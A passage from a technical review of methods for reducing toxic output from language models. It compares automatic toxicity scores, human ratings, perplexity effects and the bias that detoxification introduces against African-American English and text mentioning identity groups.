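GLOSS was compared with six other methods, none of them from the GPT-2 comparisons. The strongest was Self-Examination, a form of output filtering in which the model judges its own answer, retries up to three times if the answer fails, and then refuses to respond. It had lower toxicity than GLOSS in 3 of 12 comparisons and came close in several others, with almost no change in perplexity. Refusals may explain some of its success, and a perplexity test on fixed text can't detect them.

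Two of the 2026 studies can be roughly compared because both tested Llama 3.1 8B on the hard prompts and scored the output with Detoxify. GLOSS had a toxicity score of 0.245, compared with 0.123 for TIDE and 0.127 for RAD. GLOSS scored worse despite two advantages. Its continuations were half as long, and its score is an average instead of the worst of three. The studies sampled text differently, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the gap casts doubt on the claim by Duan and colleagues that GLOSS is the best available method.

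### Rewriting the training text

*Detoxification for LLM* combines ideas from DExperts and DAPT. Its procedure asks Qwen2.5 3B to rewrite hateful statements without the hate, while a smaller Qwen model, trained on hate speech, acts as an anti-expert. At each step, the decoding rule, called SoCD, compares the two models' probabilities and picks out the tokens that the toxic model favours most strongly relative to the other. It then lowers only their logits:

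$$z'_{t,v} = z_{t,v} - \alpha_t\, m_{t,v}\, |z^{-}_{t,v}|$$

where $z^{-}_{t,v}$ is the toxic model's logit and $m_{t,v}$ is 1 for the selected tokens and 0 for all others. The strength $\alpha_t$ isn't fixed as in DExperts. It grows with the distance between the two models' predictions, so harmless passages change less. The researchers then trained four other models on the rewritten text, as in DAPT.

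They compared the result with DExperts, LM-Steer (a steering method) and UniDetox, which trains the model on a small artificial dataset. The prompts came from ToxiGen, the collection of mostly implicit hate, and Detoxify scored 25 continuations of each prompt. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. Each cell gives results for the unmodified model, DExperts, UniDetox and the rewriting method, in that order.

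| Base model | Toxicity probability | Output perplexity | Dist-3 | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.54 / 0.48 / 0.42 / 0.18 | 17.5 / 18.1 / 11.3 / 21.5 | 0.46 / 0.46 / 0.37 / 0.22 | 31.8 / 30.8 / 31.6 / 30.8 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.59 / 0.45 / 0.28 / 0.16 | 7.5 / 10.6 / 7.0 / 18.4 | 0.44 / 0.42 / 0.27 / 0.21 | 40.9 / 37.8 / 38.7 / 38.6 |
| OPT 6.7B | 0.79 / 0.60 / 0.26 / 0.16 | 16.7 / 26.7 / 10.9 / 22.9 | 0.45 / 0.40 / 0.31 / 0.26 | 34.1 / 35.6 / 30.6 / 32.8 |
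| Falcon 7B | 0.59 / 0.29 / 0.31 / 0.13 | 10.7 / 28.2 / 10.7 / 25.0 | 0.46 / 0.40 / 0.26 / 0.21 | 39.3 / 36.8 / 34.7 / 35.1 |

Training on rewritten text gave the lowest toxicity in every comparison, but it made the output much more repetitive. Dist-3 fell by around half on most models, and perplexity on LLaMA 2 more than doubled. Guessing alone earns 25 points on MMLU, so small drops in the raw score can be large losses relative to chance. Falcon lost 4.2 of its 14.3 points above chance, or nearly 30%. GPT-2 XL scored barely above chance before the training, so its stable score is not evidence that the method preserves ability.

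DExperts did much worse here than on RealToxicityPrompts, reducing the toxicity probability of GPT-2 XL by only 11%. It reduced Falcon's by 51%, so the weakness varies by model. These reductions are relative to the unmodified models, a comparison that the 2026 replication lacked for implicit hate.

A separate test on GPT-2 XL measured how much the anti-expert contributed to the rewriting. With rewriting instructions alone, the toxicity probability fell from 0.54 to 0.48. With SoCD added, it fell to 0.26 at almost the same perplexity. A model of toxic text also accounted for most of the toxicity reduction in the original DExperts, so the idea has remained useful beyond that method.

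### The missing older methods

None of these 2026 studies ran DAPT, PPLM, GeDi, DExperts or a plain word filter on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Gemma 2. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* explains that the researchers considered most older methods too closely tied to GPT-2 and didn't want to retrain them for other models. The released helper models for DExperts and GeDi use GPT-2's vocabulary, so their token scores don't correspond to those of a model that splits text into different tokens.

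That obstacle is inconvenient but can be overcome. DExperts ran on LLaMA 2, OPT and Falcon in the rewriting study, and a few hundred comments were enough to train useful helper models for GPT-2. DAPT needs no helper model at all. A report that a new method gives the best results on Llama 3.1 therefore means only that it beat the other methods in that study. The most informative missing comparison may be with SGEAT plus output filtering, which did well in 2022 and works with any model whose weights are available for training.

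The newer studies also cover a narrow range of model sizes. Their largest model has 14 billion parameters, so the 2022 experiments remain the main evidence in this report on whether detoxification gets harder in models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

### Instruction-tuned models

The comparisons above mostly use base models because these produce more toxic text, which makes differences between methods easier to see. But most people in 2026 use models that have been trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, so much of the reduction in toxicity has already happened before any of these methods is applied. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early example, produced 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the instructions asked for respectful language, according to Wang and colleagues. SGEAT achieved a similar reduction, 27%, on their largest model.

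Instruction-tuned models still produce toxic text, however. In *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026) gave 4,000 ToxiGen prompts to instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.2 and Qwen2.5. Between 34 and 40% of the outputs scored above 0.5 on the Perspective API. The models had to continue text that was often already hateful, so the rate for ordinary requests should be far lower. The models were also good at recognising hateful text when asked. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged only about 1% of harmless statements and missed none of the hateful ones, yet 39.5% of its own continuations were toxic.

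The same study offers some evidence that training on self-written text still helps after instruction training. When a model judged its own output toxic, it wrote a cleaner version, and the researchers then trained it to prefer that version. The share of toxic outputs from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 39.5% to 20.0%, and its MMLU score stayed the same. Training on two existing datasets of rewritten toxic sentences lowered the share only to 25% and 28%. But the self-written data came from ToxiGen prompts, as did the test, which gave the method an advantage. On Llama 3.2 3B, it led another method that used the same 6,000 prompts by only three points, with 11.4% of outputs toxic compared with 14.4%.

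All of these studies leave open whether DAPT or DExperts would help an instruction-tuned model as much as a base model. DAPT's further training on plain web documents could make the model less likely to follow instructions, and DExperts could disrupt a polite refusal that needed no correction. Limited access can also rule out these methods. Many assistants are available only as an online service, and a customer who can't train the model or see its token probabilities can still filter its output.

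## Human ratings of toxicity and writing quality

Several research groups paid people to rate detoxified text. These raters confirmed that the methods reduce toxicity, but the differences between methods were much smaller in their ratings than in the automatic scores. When strongly detoxified text received a very high Perspective score, the raters usually found it harmless.

### DExperts in paired comparisons

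Liu and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to compare DExperts with GPT-2 Large, PPLM, DAPT and GeDi. They drew 120 non-toxic prompts from their test set and, for each prompt and pairing, randomly picked two continuations per method. This gave 240 pairs of texts per pairing, or 960 in total. Three workers judged which text in each pair was less toxic, which was more fluent and which was more topical, meaning that it was more natural and relevant and followed better from the prompt. Workers could also call the two texts equal.

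In all four pairings, workers more often chose DExperts as the less toxic method. Against unmodified GPT-2, it led by 10 percentage points, and workers rated the two equally fluent. DExperts had a higher perplexity than GPT-2 (32.41 versus 25.45), which suggested some loss of fluency, but workers apparently didn't notice a difference of that size.

A lead of 10 points looks small beside the fall in toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.128. But toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 continuations, while the workers saw continuations picked at random. If every prompt carried the same risk, the chance that a single continuation is toxic would be

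$$1 - (1 - 0.520)^{1/25} \approx 0.029 \quad\text{for GPT-2}, \qquad 1 - (1 - 0.128)^{1/25} \approx 0.005 \quad\text{for DExperts}$$

About 97% of GPT-2's continuations and more than 99% of DExperts' would then be nontoxic, and most pairs would contain no toxic text. Uneven risk would make the share of single continuations that are toxic somewhat higher, but Surana and colleagues measured only 4.2% for GPT-2 Small.

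By this estimate, the 10-point lead is surprisingly large, since the single-draw rates differ by only two or three points. This is probably because workers had to say which text was less toxic, so they could prefer one of two acceptable texts if the other mentioned sex or violence. Welbl and colleagues warn that such comparisons can emphasise minor changes to text that was already non-toxic.

Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on sentiment, which raters can judge in almost any text. When the models had to continue positive prompts with negative text, raters preferred DExperts in 62 to 78% of the comparisons with GPT-2, CTRL, DAPT and PPLM. GeDi controlled sentiment nearly as well as DExperts, but raters found its text much less fluent and less relevant to the prompt.

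The toxicity result is also imprecise. Suppose that workers saw a difference in toxicity in 28% of the pairs and called the rest equal, as in the similar study described next. Treating the 240 pairs as independent, the standard error of a 10-point lead is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.28 - 0.10^2}{240}} \approx 0.034$$

The true lead would then probably be between 3 and 17 points. That is enough to conclude that people find DExperts less toxic than GPT-2, but the sample is too small to show whether it reduces toxicity by a third or by nine tenths.

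### The older methods against Quark

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) compared a new training method with all the methods from the 2021 table. Quark repeatedly has GPT-2 Large write continuations, sorts them by Perspective score into five equal groups, and trains the model on them with each continuation preceded by a marker for its group. A penalty keeps the model close to the original. At generation time, the model first receives the marker for the least toxic group. This resembles the control tokens of 2020, but equal groups ensure that each marker appears often enough for the model to learn what it means.

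Raters again compared pairs of texts. In the last three columns, the first number is the percentage of judgments that favoured Quark and the second is the percentage that favoured the other method. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Method compared with Quark | Toxicity probability | Less toxic | More topical | More fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 21 / 7 | 22 / 14 | 26 / 19 |
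| PPLM | 0.518 | 20 / 8 | 23 / 14 | 27 / 17 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 15 / 6 | 21 / 13 | 29 / 15 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 14 / 10 | 18 / 18 | 26 / 21 |
| DAPT | 0.360 | 12 / 12 | 20 / 16 | 23 / 18 |

Quark's toxicity probability was 0.035, about a tenth of DAPT's, yet raters judged the two equally toxic. This is again partly because most single continuations are harmless. Quark also used the Perspective API as its training signal, so it may have learned to avoid whatever the API flags, including harmless text. In addition, Lu and colleagues scored Quark in 2022 but copied the older methods' scores from 2021. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored DAPT's text with a later classifier, DAPT's toxicity probability fell to 0.09.

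The fluency scores have a similar problem, because Lu and colleagues must have calculated perplexity differently from the study whose figures they copied. The published table gives unmodified GPT-2 a perplexity of 11.31, compared with 25.45 in 2021. Its scores for Quark (12.47) and DExperts (32.41) are therefore not directly comparable. Their raters preferred Quark's fluency to that of DExperts by only 26% to 21%.

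The older methods can also be ranked by their results against Quark. On toxicity, unmodified GPT-2 trailed Quark by 14 points, PPLM by 12, GeDi by 9 and DExperts by 4, while DAPT tied with it. On a second set of prompts, for story writing, the gaps were 12 points for GPT-2, 17 for PPLM, 5 for GeDi, 9 for DExperts and 6 for DAPT. GPT-2 and PPLM did worse than the other three both times, but the order of those three changed. With 300 judgments per pairing, each gap would have a standard error of about three points, so these ratings can't establish which of the three is the least toxic. They support the finding from the automatic scores that PPLM does little to reduce the toxicity of GPT-2 Large.

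### Readers notice GeDi's loss of fluency

The raters agree more clearly on fluency. Of the five methods in the table, GeDi lost to Quark by the widest margin on fluency, and on story prompts it lost by 41% to 14%. Other groups got similar results with different raters:

- *Fine-Grained Detoxification via Instance-Level Prefixes for Large Language Models* (2024) compares its own method with GeDi on 50 prompts, with three texts per method for each. GeDi did very well on toxicity but was less fluent and coherent.
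- For *Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022), 45 Mechanical Turk workers rated a new method against GeDi and DExperts. They found both older methods more toxic, less fluent and less grammatical than the new one, but equally coherent.
- In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), more than 80% of annotators found GeDi less topical than GPT-2, and they rated every method except DAPT as less fluent.

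The first two studies were promoting their own methods, and this may have influenced their choice of GeDi settings. The third study had no method to promote, so its result is harder to dismiss.

*GeDi* reports better results in the original tests, where the method made GPT-2 XL significantly less toxic without any loss of linguistic quality. The sampling rule may explain the difference. In those tests the model always chose the most likely token, while most later researchers sampled at random, which occasionally selects one of the unsuitable tokens that GeDi promotes. The high perplexity that Liu and colleagues measured for GeDi therefore probably reflects a loss of quality that readers can see, even if the repetition penalty exaggerates it.

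Human ratings and automatic measures of fluency don't always agree, however. The 2024 study also compared its method with a rival called SDVTR. The new method scored lower than SDVTR on the automatic measure of fluency, but human raters found it more fluent.

### Training filters, output filters and PPLM

Paired comparisons show which of two texts people prefer, but not how much of a method's output is toxic. Measuring that requires many more texts because toxic ones are rare. If 3% of one method's continuations and 1.5% of another's were toxic, raters would have to read about 1,500 randomly chosen texts per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Wang and colleagues avoided this by having workers judge only the highest-scoring of 25 continuations. Welbl and colleagues instead showed raters extra texts with high Perspective scores and corrected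 for the oversampling afterwards.

Welbl and colleagues tested three approaches on their model with 1.4 billion parameters. To test training filters, they trained models from scratch on the C4 web corpus after removing every document with a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents. Their output filter worked like the one Wang and colleagues used, with up to four continuations, but a continuation passed if it scored below 0.01 on a separate toxicity classifier. They trained this classifier, a version of BERT (a language model often used to classify text), on public comments so that they wouldn't use the Perspective API both to select text and to score it. The third approach was PPLM, with settings tuned for this model and 15 gradient steps per token.

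| Method | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Training filter at 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Training filter at 0.05 and output filter | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

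The output filter alone was more effective than the strictest training filter, and combining the two nearly eliminated toxic scores on non-toxic prompts. Adding PPLM to that combination didn't change the scores. PPLM alone worked better here than in the repeat experiments on GPT-2, and this time it had 25 continuations per prompt, like the other methods.

#### How the raters worked

Welbl and colleagues prepared 300 texts for each of the eight versions in the table, a quarter of them from toxic prompts. The continuations had up to 100 tokens and ended with a complete sentence. The 49 raters were contractors with about an hour of training, and at least three of them judged each text.

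The raters saw the prompt but judged only what the continuation added. According to the instructions, "in nice houses" is toxic when it completes a sentence about what poor people don't deserve, although the words are harmless on their own. Raters could answer "very toxic", "toxic", "not toxic" or "not sure". Welbl and colleagues counted the first two as 1 and the third as 0, discarded the few "not sure" answers and averaged the rest. They also weighted the answers to correct for the oversampling of high-scoring texts.

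The weighting gives some texts a large influence. Only 105 texts, or 35% of the sample, came from the lowest quarter of the Perspective scale, where most ordinary output falls. If three quarters of a model's output is in that range, one text there that all its raters call toxic adds 0.7 percentage points to the model's average. That matters little for the unmodified model but a lot for one whose output is almost entirely harmless.

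With few exceptions, model versions with lower average toxicity scores from the Perspective API also had lower average scores from human raters. The methods therefore reduce toxicity as people see it, which agrees with what Wang and colleagues found on larger models.

### False alarms after strong detoxification

Welbl and colleagues found that this agreement did not hold for continuations that the API scored above 0.75. The API's average score for these texts stayed at about 0.85 for every version of the model, but the average human rating fell almost to zero as detoxification became stronger. Most of the text that the API still rated as very toxic was therefore harmless.

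Some of the errors are easy to recognise. After the strictest training filter and the output filter, a continuation about learning the double bass and bassoon scored 0.95, a description of a Belgian-style ale scored 0.90, and an advertisement for a music app with "Idiot" in its name scored 0.81.

A classifier doesn't have to get worse for this to happen. Suppose that it catches 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. If 5% of a model's output is toxic, about one flagged text in nine is a false alarm. If detoxification reduces the toxic share to 0.1%, the share of false alarms among flagged texts becomes

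$$\frac{0.999 \times 0.005}{0.999 \times 0.005 + 0.001 \times 0.8} \approx 0.86$$

The number of false alarms hardly changes, but much less toxic text remains. A method that then lowers the score further may be removing only harmless text.

#### Identity terms

Texts that mention minority groups were especially common among those flagged. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all continuations from the unmodified model and in 4.1% of those with scores above 0.5. It appeared in 30.2% of the flagged continuations from the model with the strictest training filter. The share with the word "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%.

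One of the researchers read 50 of the flagged continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic and 34% unclear. Much of the flagged text about minorities may therefore have been scored correctly. The share of false alarms has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points from the sample size alone, and it depends on one reader's judgment.

The evidence on false alarms is weakest for the most aggressive intervention, which combined all three methods, because its sample contained only three texts in the highest score band. Even if every rater had called all three harmless, up to 63% of such texts could still be toxic, with 95% confidence. The steady decline in human ratings across the versions with weaker detoxification is better supported, because more high-scoring texts were available for those versions.

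### Agreement between people and classifiers

Even before detoxification, classifiers judge machine-written text less reliably than human writing. Gehman and colleagues compared the Perspective API's scores with their own toxicity labels for 100 GPT-2 continuations and 100 human-written web documents. The scores and labels had a correlation of 0.65 for the continuations and 0.83 for the documents. They agreed on whether a text was toxic for 80% of the continuations and 88% of the documents. With samples of 100, the difference in agreement could be due to chance, but the difference in correlation probably isn't. The API was trained on online comments, which don't closely resemble unfinished machine-written sentences. The documents were also longer than the continuations, which gave both the readers and the classifier more context.

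In Welbl and colleagues' data, the API also agreed with raters less when continuations of toxic prompts were under 50 words long. The standard benchmark limits texts to 20 tokens, so its scores may be less reliable than the ratings of longer texts suggest.

Welbl and colleagues also calculated rank correlations, which measure how closely a classifier's ranking of texts matches people's. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

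| Method | Perspective API and raters | BERT classifier and raters |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Training filter at 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Training filter at 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Training filter at 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| PPLM | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Output filter | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Training filter at 0.05 and output filter | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| All three | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Filtering weakened the agreement between the API's scores and human ratings, most of all when Welbl and colleagues combined the two filters. Some decline is unavoidable, because texts that are nearly all harmless are harder to rank by toxicity. But not every kind of detoxification makes the API less reliable. Human ratings and API scores correlated most strongly on PPLM's text, and adding PPLM to the two filters brought the correlation back to 0.49.

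The BERT classifier matched the human ratings better than the Perspective API did for seven of the eight versions, even where it had already been used to select the output. This result suggests that a classifier researchers train themselves can adequately replace the API, which is about to close, at least for ranking texts from one model.

#### Disagreement among the raters

The raters also disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Welbl and colleagues consider this fair and similar to the agreement in earlier studies of hate speech. Raters differed over sarcasm, neutral news about violence, quoted insults and rudeness towards hateful groups such as Nazis. One continuation, which reported that a motorbike had struck and killed a man, received three ratings of "not toxic", two of "toxic" and two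 of "not sure". Using more raters per text would make the average more stable but wouldn't resolve whether such a report counts as toxic.

Larger studies would also expose more people to toxic language. In a survey during the project, 62% of the raters said at least once that the task was worse for their well-being than similar work without such language.

### Grammar, comprehensibility and consistency

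Welbl and colleagues' raters also judged whether each text was grammatical, comprehensible, and consistent with the prompt in style and topic. Detoxification made almost no difference to the first two, and every version scored 0.97 or 0.98 out of 1 on both. Consistency varied a little more. The unmodified model scored 0.92, and the detoxified versions ranged from 0.89 with the strictest training filter plus the output filter to 0.96 with PPLM.

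Welbl and colleagues removed PPLM's most repetitive texts before the raters saw them, which made its result look better. Users would have seen those texts unless the developer applied the same check. The other results may also understate differences, since a model that already scores 0.98 leaves little room for a better one to score higher. With the strictest training filter, the model predicted ordinary text only about as well as an unmodified model a third of its size, yet raters scored its writing almost the same as before.

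## Effects on the prediction of ordinary text, dialects and identity terms

People who rate a detoxified model's writing see only the subjects and styles it still produces. If it no longer writes about Muslims, for example, they may not notice, because its other sentences can be as fluent as before. To find such gaps, researchers measure how well the model predicts each token of human-written text.

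In this test the detoxified model predicts the text, unlike in output perplexity. Researchers test every method on the same text, which they can choose by subject or dialect. Some studies instead report the loss per token, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. If the loss rises by $g$, perplexity is multiplied by $e^g$, so a rise of 0.1 increases perplexity by about 11% and a rise of 1 multiplies it by about 2.7.

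Fixed-text tests can also exaggerate the damage, because a single word with almost no probability can dominate the result, as it did for the word filter.

### Little change on average web text

Gehman and colleagues ran this check on held-out documents from the web collection that OpenAI used to train GPT-2. They left out PPLM and the word filter.

| Model | Perplexity, whole test set | Perplexity, non-toxic part |
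|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GPT-2 | 18.04 | 20.25 |
| DAPT | 18.57 | 20.79 |
| DAPT on toxic documents | 18.53 | 20.78 |
| Vocabulary shifting, $\beta = 1$ | 18.13 | 20.34 |
| Vocabulary shifting, $\beta = 3$ | 19.00 | 21.38 |
| Control tokens | 18.91 | 20.81 |

No method raised perplexity by more than 6%, and Gehman and colleagues concluded that reducing toxicity had not weakened the model. Training on toxic documents raised perplexity as much as training on clean ones, so the small increase probably comes from further training on any narrow selection of documents.

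An average over web text says almost nothing about small groups of writers, however. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, used an automatic classifier to look for African-American English, a variety with its own consistent grammar, in the collections that developers use for training. It accounted for only about 0.03% of the documents in OpenWebText. Suppose that detoxification made a model's perplexity on those documents a hundred times as high and left everything else unchanged. If the documents are of average length, the overall loss would rise by

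$$0.0003 \times \ln 100 \approx 0.0014$$

and GPT-2's perplexity would go from 18.04 to 18.06. To detect such damage, researchers have to test the dialect separately.

### Larger increases for African-American English and identity terms

For *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, researchers at UC Berkeley and the University of Washington applied DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering to GPT-2 Medium. They took the training data for all four methods from the same set of Jigsaw comments, so DAPT trained on non-toxic comments rather than the clean web documents used in the 2020 and 2021 comparisons.

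The researchers measured perplexity on three sets of non-toxic tweets. The first was in African-American English, and the second contained versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, the variety that the study associates with white Americans. The third consisted of 1,000 tweets with at least one of 26 identity terms, such as "gay", "transgender", "Mexican" or "Muslim". To check that detoxification worked, the researchers also measured perplexity on a set of toxic tweets, where it rose sharply, as intended.

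Perplexity also rose on the harmless tweets, most of all on the African-American English and identity-term sets. With PPLM, it grew by a factor of 2.1 on White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets with identity terms. The researchers reported no perplexity for output filtering because the filter acts only after the model has finished generating text.

Unmodified GPT-2 had about three times as high a perplexity on African-American English as on White-aligned English. This ratio rose to almost 400 as researchers strengthened GeDi's detoxification by raising its exponent $\omega$.

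At GeDi's default of $\omega = 30$, perplexity was nearly infinite, so the main results for GeDi use $\omega = 0.3$. An example shows why the default fails this test. Suppose that an identity term is twice as likely under GeDi's toxic label as under its non-toxic one, while other words are equally likely under both. At the start of a text, with a learned scale of 1, the probability of the non-toxic class is 1/3 after the identity term and 1/2 after any other word. Relative to the other words, the identity term keeps only this share of its weight:

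$$\left(\frac{1/3}{1/2}\right)^{30} \approx 0.000005$$

With $\omega = 0.3$, the word would keep 89% of its weight. At the default setting, one such word adds about 12 to the loss, and a few in every tweet are enough to make perplexity enormous. DExperts, which the study didn't test, would leave the word a quarter of its weight at $\alpha = 2$. The GeDi perplexities in the main results therefore come from a much weaker version than the ones people use to generate text. The near-infinite perplexity at the default setting was measured on text that GeDi would almost never write.

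The dialect comparison has some weaknesses. The methods learned from online comments, and the researchers acknowledge that part of the increase probably comes from the change to Twitter. That change affects both dialect sets, but according to *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), paid workers wrote the standard versions. These may be tidier than real tweets and so easier to predict. The tweets with identity terms have no matched counterparts, so the contrast between 4.3 and 2.1 may partly reflect slang or spelling.

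The researchers used the Perspective API to decide which tweets were non-toxic, but the API tends to give African-American English higher toxicity scores. The test set may therefore lack many of the harmless tweets that a toxicity classifier is most likely to misjudge, so the results could understate the harm.

### Ratings of continuations in the two dialects

Crowdworkers in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* also noticed the difference. The researchers used the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect as prompts and generated 30 more tokens. For each prompt, three workers compared a continuation from unmodified GPT-2 with one from a randomly chosen detoxification method on toxicity, fluency, relevance to the topic and similarity of style.

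Every method reduced toxicity, but output filtering helped little on toxic prompts because GPT-2 rarely produced a harmless continuation to select. Only DAPT kept its fluency. The methods did worse on every measure of quality after prompts in African-American English, with the largest drop in relevance. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations for relevance half as often after those prompts as after White-aligned ones.

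In one published pair of prompts, the speaker confronts a man who is disrespecting a woman and tells him that she may be a virgin. After the White-aligned version, PPLM continued with her wish that he would leave her alone. After the African-American version, PPLM wrote about heaven and Michigan, and GeDi wrote a string of unconnected words. The two versions differ in more than dialect, because the second also capitalizes "Virgin", which may explain why PPLM mentioned heaven.

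If each prompt went to only one method, each method had about a dozen prompts per dialect, which is too few to rank the methods by the size of the drop. However, the drop appeared for all of them and is consistent with the perplexities.

### Biased labels as an explanation

The study attributes these failures to the training labels, which could be biased for two reasons. Annotators who don't know African-American English may mistake ordinary expressions for abuse. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so the names of those groups appear unusually often in toxic comments. A classifier can therefore learn to treat the dialect or the names themselves as signs of toxicity.

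DAPT trains on comments labelled non-toxic, in which the dialect and the identity terms are too rare, so the model gradually becomes worse at predicting them. PPLM, GeDi and output filtering use a model that has learned to associate the dialect and the terms falsely with toxicity. As a result, PPLM and GeDi steer away from harmless text, and filtering discards it. Stronger detoxification makes the problem worse with every method.

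Welbl and colleagues found that the Perspective API scored 27.9% of tweets in African-American English above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of those in White-aligned English. When they used the tweets as prompts for their 1.4-billion-parameter model, the toxicity probability was 0.72 after African-American prompts and 0.59 after White-aligned ones. With the strictest training filter, these figures fell to 0.22 and 0.14. Human raters, however, found the two sets of continuations about equally toxic, with average scores of 0.11 and 0.10 before filtering and 0.02 and 0.04 after it. Each set had only 100 texts, giving standard errors between 0.02 and 0.04, so the raters could have missed a small difference. At least part of the gap in the automatic scores probably comes from the classifier.

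Neither study tested the explanation directly by repeating the detoxification with corrected labels. Some of the damage could instead arise because the dialect was already rare in the models' original training data, which might make it easier to lose.

Speakers of African-American English may have to switch to standard English to get useful answers from a detoxified model. A model can also avoid a whole subject. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* mentions Microsoft's Zo chatbot, which could discuss Christianity but not Islam.

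### Training filters and the loss of coverage

Welbl and colleagues also measured how well the models they trained on filtered web text predict fixed text. The next table shows the loss per token on three kinds of text and the accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage.

| Model | Loss, least toxic web documents | Loss, most toxic web documents | Loss, Wikipedia | LAMBADA accuracy (%) |
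|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion parameters, unfiltered | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 | 50.1 |
| Filter at 0.2 | 2.33 | 3.16 | 2.93 | 48.5 |
| Filter at 0.1 | 2.32 | 3.28 | 2.97 | 43.9 |
| Filter at 0.05 | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 | 34.9 |
| 417 million parameters, unfiltered | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 | 41.9 |

The strictest filter removed most of the large model's advantage over the small one on ordinary text, and on LAMBADA the large model did clearly worse than the small one. Loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and 34% on the most toxic ones. Perplexity rose more, by 19% on the least toxic documents and by a factor of about 2.5 on the most toxic ones.

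The mildest filter looks like a much better choice. It accounted for 0.54 of the 0.90 increase on the most toxic text but hardly affected the other columns. Most of the damage to the prediction of ordinary text came with the final step from 0.1 to 0.05, which removed more than half of the remaining documents.

Filtering toxic text out of the training data also makes a model's hidden states less useful for detecting toxicity. When Welbl and colleagues trained PPLM's toxicity classifier on the filtered model's hidden states, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, dropped from 0.78 to 0.73. A developer who combines filtering with this kind of steering therefore has a slightly weaker classifier to steer with.

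#### Text about and by different groups

To see which groups filtering disadvantages, Welbl and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia sentences from BOLD, including 3,204 about male and female actors and 7,657 about Americans of four ethnic backgrounds. They also used 10,000 tweets from each of the two dialect groups. They compared each filtered model with the unfiltered one on every set, to control for some text being harder to predict even without filtering.

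Before filtering, the model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for sentences about women. The results for ethnic groups show that filtering can create a new bias as well as strengthen an old one. Sentences about Hispanic Americans initially had the lowest loss of the four groups (3.46, compared with 3.68 for European Americans), but filtering raised it the most.

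Even before filtering, the model predicted African-American English less well than White-aligned English, with a loss of 5.53 compared with 4.77, or about twice the perplexity. Filtering widened the gap. This agrees with the results for GPT-2 Medium, although Welbl and colleagues used a different base model and a different kind of detoxification.

### A small loss gap can hide a large bias

Fixed-text tests can also miss bias entirely. Welbl and colleagues proved this for output filtering by treating the model and its filter as one system. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model writes a text $x$ of $n$ tokens, and $c(x)$ the probability that the filter accepts it. The filter accepts even the texts it dislikes with a small probability $\varepsilon$, because otherwise the system might keep trying forever. If it rejects a text, the model writes a new one. The system as a whole then produces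 $x$ with probability

$$p'(x) = \frac{p(x)\,c(x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x} p(x)\,c(x)$$

where $Z$ is the overall acceptance rate. Since $Z$ can't exceed 1 and $c(x)$ is never below $\varepsilon$, it follows that

$$p'(x) \ge \varepsilon\, p(x)$$

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides and dividing by the number of tokens gives

$$\text{increase in loss per token} \le -\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

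For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a text of 20 tokens, the limit is $4.605 / 20 \approx 0.23$, so perplexity can rise by at most 26%. For 100 tokens, the maximum rise is below 5%.

Now suppose that a filter wrongly treats every mention of women as toxic. It accepts such texts 1% of the time and all other texts every time. If half of the model's texts mention women, their share of the output falls to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.01}{0.5 \times 0.01 + 0.5} \approx 0.01$$

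Mentions of women have almost disappeared from the output, yet the loss on text about women has risen by at most 0.23 per token. This is because the filter rejects each text as a whole, while the measure spreads that single penalty over all the text's tokens. A stricter filter hardly makes the effect easier to detect, because the maximum increase depends on the logarithm of $\varepsilon$, so reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.0001 to 0.00000001 only doubles it.

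Welbl and colleagues also calculated upper limits on the loss increase for a filter that returns the best of four texts. These ranged from 0.09 to 0.13 across the two genders and four ethnic groups in BOLD. The limits are low and similar, but they can't show that the filter treats the groups equally. Output filtering leaves the perplexity of the model's own predictions unchanged, as is commonly held, but the text that reaches the user comes from a different distribution, which this calculation takes into account.

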